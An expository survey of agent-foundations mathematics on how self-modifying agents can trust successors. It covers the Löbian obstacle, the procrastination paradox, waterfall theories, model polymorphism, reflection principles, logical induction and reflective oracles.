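An agent can still certify a weaker successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe a tower of theories in which $T_0$ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each $T_{n+1}$ consists of $T_n$ and the soundness schema for $T_n$. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses $T_0$ and cannot justify another rewrite.

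A taller tower of theories gives the agent more handovers, but still only finitely many. This holds even if the numbering extends past all the finite numbers into the infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than the agent that built it. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, proves this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once. An agent whose theory includes the soundness schema for PA can prove the general result, but a successor that uses only PA cannot.

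### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust is also dangerous, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

Suppose an agent's goal is to get a button pressed, and it fully trusts its later self. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is achieved, so it decides that it can wait. But it reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

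An agent that uses ZFC and has no soundness schema cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. A repair therefore has to permit safe handovers without permitting endless delay. This is hard because, according to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest patches lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

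### The waterfall

Herreshoff's waterfall reverses the tower, so that $T_0$ proves the soundness of $T_1$, $T_1$ proves the soundness of $T_2$, and so on without end. The simplest version fails. All the theories follow the same pattern, so raising every index in a $T_0$ proof by one produces a $T_1$ proof. $T_0$ can therefore prove that its own theorems are also theorems of $T_1$. Since $T_0$ also proves that $T_1$ is sound, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

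The working version puts a guard, $\psi(n)$, in front of the schema:

$$T_n=\text{PA}+\big\{\psi(n)\rightarrow\big(\Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi(x)\rightarrow\varphi(x)\big)\big\}\qquad\text{for every formula }\varphi$$

Logicians encode proofs as numbers, and $\psi(n)$ is the statement that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Anyone can check this for a particular $n$ by calculation, so each $T_n$ proves its own guard and obtains the schema for $T_{n+1}$. But none of the theories can prove that the guard holds for every $n$, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. Without that, raising the indices no longer yields a proof of $T_0$'s own soundness. (Each theory's definition mentions the next, which looks circular. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence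 of theories fits a definition of this sort.)

The waterfall permits an endless line of successors, none weaker than PA, and each predecessor can trust its successor about any statement. However, $T_0$ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the guard held for every $n$. An agent that reasons with $T_0$ would therefore conclude that the guard fails for some $n$, which means that ZFC, the standard set theory, is inconsistent.

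The agent would also procrastinate. It would prove the false theorem that some later agent in the line will find that its guard fails, lose trust in its successor and press the button. If ZFC is consistent, no agent's guard ever fails, so no agent ever presses the button.

No choice of guard can remove all the false theorems. A theory is 2-consistent if adding any true statement of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that …", where the rest is mechanically checkable, produces no contradiction. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses Walsh's earlier proof with Fedor Pakhomov that no computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. A waterfall in which every theory was sound and proved the full soundness schema for the next would be such a sequence,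 so any computable waterfall with unlimited trust must contain theories that prove falsehoods.

### The consistency waterfall

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids the false theorems by limiting the trust. The guard stays the same, but each theory proves only that the next one is consistent:

$$T_n=\text{PA}+\big(\psi(n)\rightarrow\text{Con}(T_{n+1})\big)$$

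If ZFC is consistent, all of these theories are sound. Logicians already knew that such a sequence exists. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the theorem, which answered a question of Gaifman's.

If a successor's theory is consistent, that is enough to justify trusting the successor's proofs of claims that a single counterexample would refute. Suppose the successor proves that its plan will never destroy the world, but the plan does destroy it at some step. If the world is computable, a finite calculation can show this. The successor's theory includes PA, so it can also prove the result of that calculation, which would make the theory inconsistent. The agent has a proof that the theory is consistent, so it can rule this out and accept the claim. The same argument covers the two register conditions, because simple arithmetic can show that a pair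 is wrong.

The claim that somebody will eventually press the button doesn't qualify, because no finite calculation can show that the button will never be pressed. The agent can't rely on its successor's proof of that claim, so it presses the button itself. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* notes that designs that do press the button lack some of the trust in successors that researchers wanted.

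Fallenstein and Soares extend this limited trust to expected utility by having the agent compare an action with a fallback action. If utility is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps can add only about 0.05 to the total. If the action is worse than the fallback, a long enough calculation will therefore show it, provided that the utilities and discount factors are computable. This means the agent can trust its successor on the claim "This action is at least as good as the fallback." The agent still uses the ordinary formula for discounted utility, but it only improves on a fallback and doesn't look for the best action.

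The agent also has to switch theories at every handover. Each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, which $T_{n+1}$ can't prove itself. Fallenstein points out that little strength is lost, because from some point on all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength. But PA can't prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh state that this is true of every computable sequence of consistent theories extending PA, so an agent that reasons in PA can verify each step individually but can't prove that all of them hold.

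### Model polymorphism

Another of Fallenstein's designs, parametric polymorphism (later model polymorphism), lets every agent in the line use the same theory. It adds a symbol $\kappa$ that stands for some natural number, with no axiom to fix its size, and this schema:

$$\kappa>0\rightarrow\big(\Box\varphi(\kappa)\rightarrow\varphi(\kappa-1)\big)$$

If $\kappa$ is positive and a successor proves something about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude the same thing about $\kappa-1$. The agent's goal has to take the form "the world is safe for the next $\kappa$ steps".

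Suppose $\kappa$ is 3. The agent needs steps 1, 2 and 3 to be safe. It checks step 1 itself and then hands over to a successor that acts only on proofs that steps 2, 3 and 4 are safe. The agent can rely on those proofs for one step fewer than they cover, so it concludes that steps 2 and 3 are safe, which is all it needs. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve the successor without knowing $\kappa$.

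The theory is consistent because the schema is trivially true when $\kappa$ is 0. If all the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is $n$, then every theorem is also true when $\kappa$ is $n$, which is what the schema requires when $\kappa$ is $n+1$. So $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily large.

An agent of this kind also presses the button. Its goal becomes "somebody presses the button within $\kappa$ steps", and it can't rule out that $\kappa$ is 0, so waiting might miss the deadline.

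The drawback is that every goal must break down into steps, and the agent's guarantee covers only the first $\kappa$ of them. Including $\kappa$ makes the proof work, but nobody has a good account of what it would represent to a rational agent. An agent with ordinary goals has no obvious reason to care about the next $\kappa$ steps in particular.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented model polymorphism in 2015 in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. According to the external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), it was the first general-purpose proof system to support towers of self-reasoning of any chosen depth. Each extra layer requires assuming that another inaccessible cardinal exists, a set so large that ZFC can't prove there are any. The motivating problem was an operating system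 that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. The reviewer noted that nobody had yet used the method to verify a program that updates itself.

### Three harder tests

By 2015 the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism both avoided the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but the researchers were still dissatisfied with them. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), which summarizes a MIRI workshop held that summer, describes three tests meant to identify what was missing.

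In the imitation test, an agent must make a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees an exact copy of itself take some action in the same situation, and it can prove that the copy acts only on proofs of safety. Taking the same action would save time, but neither repair lets the agent do so on these grounds. A waterfall agent can rely on the next theory in the sequence, but the copy uses the same theory as the agent. A polymorphic agent can trust the copy about later steps but not about what to do now.

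One reader objected that an agent should fail this test. If a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, the agent would infer that the action must be safe and take it, whichever action the predictor named. In response, the summary's author limited the test to copies that had decided without imitating anyone else.

In the notebook test, an agent whose memory is nearly full proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should act on a proof that $\varphi$ is provable, or on any longer chain of that kind, as though it had proved $\varphi$ itself. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem, because an agent watching its copy can't tell how long the chain was.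 According to the summary, it doesn't overcome the original obstacle either.

A related idea may still be enough for the simplest cases. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets a basic form of tiling by having the agent prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. In the register example, the agent stops at line 3. Designers who believe that the theory is sound can infer line 4 themselves. If they are right, the successor is safe, but the agent hasn't proved that it is.

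The third test is whether an agent with a strict safety requirement wants to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe later. A waterfall agent can avoid this by moving to the next theory, but it then has to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. Model polymorphism passes because the agent can approve of leaving its code unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that this passes the test only technically, because the agent trusts its future self merely for being in the future.

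### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't expect realistic AI systems to work like their model, but the announcement of their paper defends using proofs because of how risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 self-modifications has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Risk doesn't build up this way with proofs, because whatever follows from true axioms is also true. The announcement also compares the problem to chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to build a practical chess program.

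A commenter objected that AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one design is unlikely to be relevant. On this view, the model deserves no more attention than a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. The reply was that a formal model at least lets researchers identify what it can't do. This model has no satisfactory version for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power, as the announcement acknowledges.

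Experience with program verification suggests a more practical objection. No program can answer every question about every other program, but engineers routinely verify real software. Their tools return a proof, a counterexample or no answer, and engineers can run such a tool on its own code just as they would on any other program. An agent could likewise make only the modifications it can verify.

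This works well for a specification such as "never read memory before allocating it". The agent in the register example can easily analyse its successor's code, but it gets stuck because its specification is that whatever the successor proves is true. Open Philanthropy's external reviewer says specialists already know that a system can check its own proofs soundly only with some layering of theories, such as the one that inaccessible cardinals provide. Verification practice therefore doesn't refute the Löbian obstacle, though it suggests that most useful specifications avoid it.

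An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, proposed building a tall enough tower. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that finite towers help "in a sense", but said MIRI was studying the obstacle because it saw it as a symptom of a gap in existing models of reasoning and hoped to learn about that gap. MIRI wasn't planning to run arithmetical agents, so picking a big number for them would not serve that purpose. The same reviewer suggested a modular agent that improves one component at a time while preserving weak properties of each. Soares answered that MIRI had tried this and found that it didn't help.

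The tall tower is a good engineering solution, since a system may never need more than a billion approved rewrites. But it is a poor account of what a reflective agent should believe about its own reasoning, because an agent with a billion rewrites left still can't certify an exact copy of itself.

Both internal reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would face the obstacle. One expected such systems to reason mainly by heuristics and to use logic only where it was useful. The other thought the problem would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. This reviewer endorsed the view of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that stable self-improvement is a separate problem. Christiano expects any human-level reasoner to handle it as one more decision made under uncertainty about logic, so researchers could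 leave the problem to such a system.

Soares conceded much of this, saying that people more or less manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that heuristics don't make the problem irrelevant, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. Fallenstein and Soares had already found some support for this view when a probabilistic system that Christiano and others designed to get around the Löbian obstacle procrastinated in almost the same way as the proof-based ones.

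Later work has mostly moved away from proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, which needs a separate argument.

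## Probabilities about one's own future beliefs

An agent that reasons with probabilities needs to decide how far its successor's opinions should change its own, but it doesn't need to prove that the successor is always right. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for the simplest case, in which the successor is the same person a little later.

### Treating a later self as an expert

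Let $Cr_0(A)$ be a person's present credence in a claim $A$, meaning the probability they give it, and let $Cr_1(A)$ be their credence at some later time. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is:

$$Cr_0\big(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r\big)=r$$

Suppose the walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and is about to hear an imperfect forecast. A forecast of rain, which the walker expects with probability 0.6, would raise this credence to 0.9, and a dry forecast would lower it to 0.15. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6, the walker's current credence. Anyone who obeys the principle has a current credence equal to the average of their possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is.

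Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 0.5 chance of later having credence 0.9 in $A$, but gives $A$ a probability of only 0.5 on the supposition that this happens. A bookmaker pays the walker 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if $A$ is true, and they agree to cancel the sale unless the walker's credence reaches 0.9. If it does, the walker will be willing to buy the ticket back for 90 cents, a loss of 40 cents. The bookmaker also bets the walker 20 cents, at even odds, that the credence won't reach 0.9. The walker therefore loses 20 cents either way, by losing 40 cents on the ticket and winning 20 on the bet if the credence reaches 0.9, or by losing the bet if it doesn't.

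Following the principle is still a mistake in some cases. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure they will take it knows what their later credence will be, so the principle requires them to be 99 per cent sure already. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and to remember only that they eat spaghetti on 10 per cent of evenings. The principle requires them to give "I am eating spaghetti" a probability of 0.1 while they are looking at the plate. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses and the sirens.

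Briggs restricts the principle to people who are certain that their later evidence will be true and that they will respond to it by conditionalization, which means adopting the credence they now have on the supposition of that evidence. The principle then follows by averaging. Given any piece of evidence that would lead to a later credence of $r$ in $A$, the person's present credence in $A$ is already $r$, so the average over all such evidence is also $r$.

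Everyone else needs a correction:

$$Cr_0\big(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r\big)=r-D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of $r$ to exceed what the evidence supports. Suppose a magician can persuade anybody that he knows how a fair coin landed. There is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, and otherwise he guesses. A person who foresees becoming certain of heads should now give heads a probability of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so $D_r$ is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. In the simplest version of the drug case, $D_r$ is 0.99 minus the present credence, so foreseeing the later confidence does not change the present credence.

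The corrected formula follows from the ordinary axioms of probability, so Bayesian reasoning covers this case without any new principle. An agent can correct for its successor's error as it would for a thermometer that reads a few degrees too high. But it must first estimate the error, which is difficult if the successor understands the evidence better than the agent does.

Briggs replies that the Dutch book exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence. People who expect to take the drug lose money because they foresee that they will bet badly, and foreseeing this is not a mistake. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise treats van Fraassen's original principle as one about learning and other favourable changes of belief.

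### A sentence about its own probability

Briggs's proof also assumes perfect introspection, meaning that agents are certain of their own exact credences. This assumption leads to a contradiction for an agent that can form sentences about its own credences.

Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "the agent's probability for $G$ is less than 0.5". Suppose the agent gives $G$ a probability below 0.5, such as 0.3. If it knows this, it is certain that $G$ is true and should give it 1. If it gives $G$ 0.5 or more and knows this, it is certain that $G$ is false and should give it 0.

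Alfred Tarski had used a similar sentence, the liar's "this sentence is false", to show that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. For all rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

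$$a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathbb{P}\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

$\mathbb{P}$ is the agent's probability assignment. $P$ is the symbol for that assignment in the agent's own language, and the corner marks turn a sentence into its name.

The agent can now assign $G$ a probability of 0.5. It is certain that its probability for $G$ lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it considers a value just below 0.5 as likely as a value of 0.5 or just above. Since $G$ is true if and only if the value is below 0.5, its probability is 0.5. The agent must not combine these certainties into the single claim that the value is within every margin of 0.5, because that would mean the value is exactly 0.5, and the contradiction would return.

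The proof that such an assignment exists starts with any coherent assignment $\mathbb{P}$, meaning one that respects the laws of logic and probability. It then forms the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "$P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ is between $a$ and $b$", where $P$ refers to $\mathbb{P}$. These assignments describe $\mathbb{P}$ correctly, but they may not describe themselves correctly. The goal is to show that some assignment belongs to its own set.

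Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one under conditions that hold here:

- The space of coherent assignments is compact and convex, which roughly means that it has no missing edges and contains every average of its members.
- No collection is empty. Interpreting the symbol $P$ as $\mathbb{P}$ and giving every true sentence 1 and every false sentence 0 always produces a member.
- Each collection is convex, because if two assignments are certain of the same statements, so is their average.
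- The collections have a closed graph. If a sequence of assignments approaches a limit, and a sequence of members of their collections also approaches a limit, the second limit belongs to the collection of the first.

The margin of error is needed to meet the last condition. Suppose a sequence of assignments gives some sentence probabilities 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, with a limit of 0.5. If the agent had to know exact values, each assignment's collection would contain only assignments that give probability 1 to the claim that the value is below 0.5. Their limit would also give this claim probability 1, even though the limiting value is 0.5. Requiring the agent to know only open intervals avoids this problem, because any open interval containing 0.5 also contains all but finitely many of the earlier values.

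Kakutani's theorem gives no way to compute the assignment. Yudkowsky cautioned in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that the Löbian obstacle therefore remained, and that removing it would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Christiano also asked for an assignment that is definable by an ordinary formula and reflective about that formula. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* applies Kakutani's theorem again to look for one.

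### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

Armstrong pointed out that the margin of error also blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. That proof includes a step from "provable" to "provably provable", and only a weaker version of this step holds for probabilities. An agent that assigns a statement a probability of at least 0.9 can be certain that it assigns more than 0.899, but it can't always be certain that it assigns at least 0.9.

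Suppose the agent tries to imitate Löb's proof for some statement $\varphi$. It constructs a sentence $L$ equivalent to "if my probability for $L$ is at least 0.9, then $\varphi$". Following Löb's steps, it can show that $\varphi$ holds if its probability for $L$ is at least, say, 0.901. To prove $L$, it would have to show this for 0.9, so it can't complete the argument.

Armstrong also found a counterexample to the theorem itself. The agent is certain that 0 = 1 is false, and it knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.9. An implication with a false premise is true, so the agent can also prove "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem applied, the agent could then prove that 0 = 1, which it has already refuted. A proof-based agent can't make this argument,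 because it cannot prove its own consistency.

The obstacle therefore depends on belief being all or nothing. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) shows that it affects the most popular axioms for the logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. The paper offers two sets of axioms that avoid the obstacle. However, *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* explains that some results about decision-making by proof don't carry over directly when Löb's theorem is given up, including a "Löbian handshake" that lets agents cooperate.

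An agent that escapes the theorem may still trust its later self without good reason. *Vingean Reflection* notes that Christiano's system still procrastinates, and a simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the button-pressing agent uses the same reflective assignment $\mathbb{P}$ at every step. Let $B_n$ be the claim that it will press the button after step $n$. At step $n$, it waits if $\mathbb{P}(B_n)$ is at least 0.9 and presses otherwise.

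1. Suppose $\mathbb{P}(B_5)$ were below 0.9.
2. Pressing after step 6 implies pressing after step 5, so $\mathbb{P}(B_6)$ would be below 0.9 too.
3. The agent would be certain of this, because it knows its own probabilities to within any margin.
4. It also knows its own rule, so it would be certain that it will press at step 6.
5. It would then be certain of $B_5$, which contradicts line 1.

$\mathbb{P}(B_5)$ is therefore at least 0.9, and the same argument works for every other step. So the agent never presses the button, even though it always remains at least 90 per cent sure that it will press it later.

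### A market in mathematical claims

Like ordinary probability theory, Christiano's assignment gives every theorem a probability of 1, so it can't represent uncertainty about what a successor's program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for a reasoner that has to work out such facts over time.

Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 dollars for a share in every sentence. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process produces theorems. By day $n$, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

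Traders can exploit mistakes in the prices. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the deductive process has listed the theorem, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit after risking only a fixed sum. A trader can also profit without determining which sentences are true. Suppose it buys 10 shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and 10 shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. If the deductive process then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars, even if neither sentence is provable alone.

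Garrabrant and colleagues call an assignment of true or false to every sentence a "world", and they value a trader's holdings in each world that the theorems listed so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

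This is a weaker version of the Dutch book standard. A traditional bookmaker can beat anyone who has not worked out a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a reasoner that knows all logical truths is safe. Limiting the bookmakers' computing time makes the standard achievable.

The traders must also adjust their orders continuously as prices change. If a trader buys the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise, there is no price at which the trader does neither. If its orders have to change continuously from buying to selling, there is such a price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to all the traded sentences at once. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives each efficient trader a budget and combines the traders into a single trading firm. It then sets prices so that the firm's trades on day $n$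 can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, which keeps its total gain from ever exceeding a dollar.

The resulting prices often become accurate long before a proof appears. Suppose a successor's program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this and each run takes longer than the last. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor will give a probability near 1 to "run $n$ outputs 0, 1 or 2" by day $n$, however long that run takes. This is the kind of confidence the Vingean principle requires, since the reasoner hasn't computed the output. For any computable length, a logical inductor also becomes almost certain that its own axioms lead to no contradiction within that many symbols, although its probability that they are consistent in general never reaches 1.

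### What the self-trust theorems cover

A logical inductor satisfies a version of van Fraassen's principle. Take a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ that is easy to write down, and let $f(n)$ be some day after day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\approx_n\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n$ is the list of prices on day $n$, $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the reasoner's expectation on that day, and $\approx_n$ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. As in the walker's case, today's probability matches the average of the later ones.

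A stronger theorem concerns what the reasoner should think on the supposition that it will later be confident. Roughly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\mid\mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

Even if a logical inductor currently assigns $\varphi$ a low probability, the probability it assigns to $\varphi$ conditional on its later probability for $\varphi$ being above 0.95 is at least about 0.95.

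The exact theorem has to be weaker because of self-referential sentences. Let $\varphi$ be "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents". Given that the price will be 50 cents or more, $\varphi$ is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability near 0, but van Fraassen's principle would require at least 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises above $p$. Given that its later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the reasoner gives $\varphi$ a probability of about 0.5. For a sentence about the same day's price, such as "my price today is below 80 cents", the market's prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

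*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical inductors as having "strong trust in their own reasoning process", but this trust is in what the same algorithm will output on a later day. The algorithm cannot take a drug, forget things or receive a faulty edit, so the cases that defeat van Fraassen's principle never arise. A real agent must also consider whether its machine will still be running that algorithm, which requires evidence about the machine and something like Briggs's correction. The theorems also don't cover a successor that reasons by a different algorithm.

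These theorems also describe what happens to a sequence of sentences only in the long run, as $n$ grows, and there is no computable bound on how long the reasoner takes to get there. So they give no guarantee to an agent deciding today whether to accept a particular rewrite. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and point out that it doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to spend time on.

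Combining a logical inductor with the button rule shows why decisions need separate treatment. Suppose that on day $n$ an agent waits if its price for "I will press the button on some day after day $n$" is at least 90 cents, and otherwise presses. If it pressed on infinitely many days, all of these sentences would be true, and each could be proved by running the agent's code up to the next press. The market's prices would come to reflect this pattern and approach a dollar, so the agent would stop pressing. It can therefore press only finitely often. After its last press, it waits forever while remaining at least 90 per cent sure that it will press again. An agent that started after that day would never press the button.

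The agent may watch itself wait day after day without changing its mind. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit is also guaranteed to come to believe every true generalisation as it sees more instances. The agent may therefore never come to believe "I never press the button again", even if it is true.

The outcome changes if the agent instead asks whether it will press the button within the next thousand days. If it had stopped pressing for good, the answer would always be no, and a finite calculation could show this each time. The market price would come to reflect this pattern too, so it would fall below 90 cents and the agent would press. The consistency waterfall similarly limited what proof-based agents could take on trust.

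## Agents that model a world containing themselves

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, but it doesn't act or model a world. An agent that acts needs hypotheses about its surroundings, and if it is part of those surroundings, at least one hypothesis should describe a world that contains the agent. AIXI, the standard ideal of a learning agent, has no such hypothesis.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

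As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, Hutter built AIXI by extending Ray Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences to agents whose actions affect what they see next. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns percepts, possibly at random. Its starting weight is

$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$. A 10-bit environment starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment with about one in a million. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule after every percept. Before every action, it works out the expected discounted reward of each possible plan under the weighted mixture of hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best plan.

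The mixture predicts well in any world it includes. For each such world $\nu$, it gives every sequence of percepts at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives that sequence. If a deterministic 20-bit program runs the world, the mixture gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, however long the sequence gets. The mixture can therefore give the percept that actually comes next a probability of one half or less at most 20 times.

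AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, raising its estimates as it runs longer. The mixture of these environments is also in this class, but AIXI itself is not, because choosing an action requires knowing which of two values is higher. Estimates that can only rise don't settle this, since an action currently estimated at 0.5 may later overtake one estimated at 0.6. Meulemans and colleagues add that no program can reliably find AIXI's choices, even if it can revise its answer forever. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so the guarantee of good predictions no longer applies.

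Extra computing power doesn't close the gap between an agent and the hypotheses it can consider. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, would let an agent predict ordinary programs perfectly. But the agent would then be a program with a halting oracle, so to model a world containing itself, it would need hypotheses that include such programs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that the same mismatch returns with every stronger oracle of this deterministic kind. The tower of proof systems had a similar defect, since each theory could be used to justify trust only in the theories below it.

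### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the climb with a single oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult it themselves. Let $M$ be a program that can toss coins and query the oracle $O$, and let $p$ be a rational number between 0 and 1. The query $(M,p)$ asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle is reflective if, for every such query:

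$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Longrightarrow\;O(M,p)=1\text{ with certainty}$$

$$P(M^O=0)>1-p\;\Longrightarrow\;O(M,p)=0\text{ with certainty}$$

$M^O$ is the output of $M$ when $M$ runs with this oracle. If neither condition holds, the oracle may return either answer or randomize between them with any probability.

The oracle must sometimes answer randomly, because a program can query it about itself and then output the opposite of the answer. Let $M$ query $(M,0.5)$ and output 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were below 0.5, $1-x$ would be above 0.5 and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making $x$ equal to 1. If $x$ were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making $x$ equal to 0. The only consistent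 value is therefore 0.5, the same probability that Christiano's reflective assignment gives to the sentence $G$.

The oracle also has some freedom in its answers about programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Under a slightly stricter definition, its answers must also switch from 1 to 0 at a single cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.4, it treats the program as though it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Another program can find this cutoff to any precision by querying one threshold after another.

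### Why such an oracle exists

Kakutani's theorem, which also gave Christiano and his co-authors their reflective probabilities, supplies the proof. A candidate oracle consists of two tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program outputs 1. Each candidate determines a collection of revised candidates, which have to follow two rules:

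- The revised answer to $(M,p)$ is 1 if the old table puts $M$'s probability above $p$, and 0 if it puts it below $p$. If the two are equal, any probability will do.
- The revised probability for a program comes from running it for one step and looking up what happens next in the old tables. After a coin toss or an oracle query, it is the average over the possible next states. A program that has just output 1 gets 1, and one that has just output 0 gets 0.

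A candidate is a reflective oracle if it belongs to its own collection. The contrary program's entry is then 0.5 in both tables.

The theorem applies because the oracle may answer anything at the threshold, which gives the collections a closed graph. The margin of error had the same effect in the proof for Christiano's assignment.

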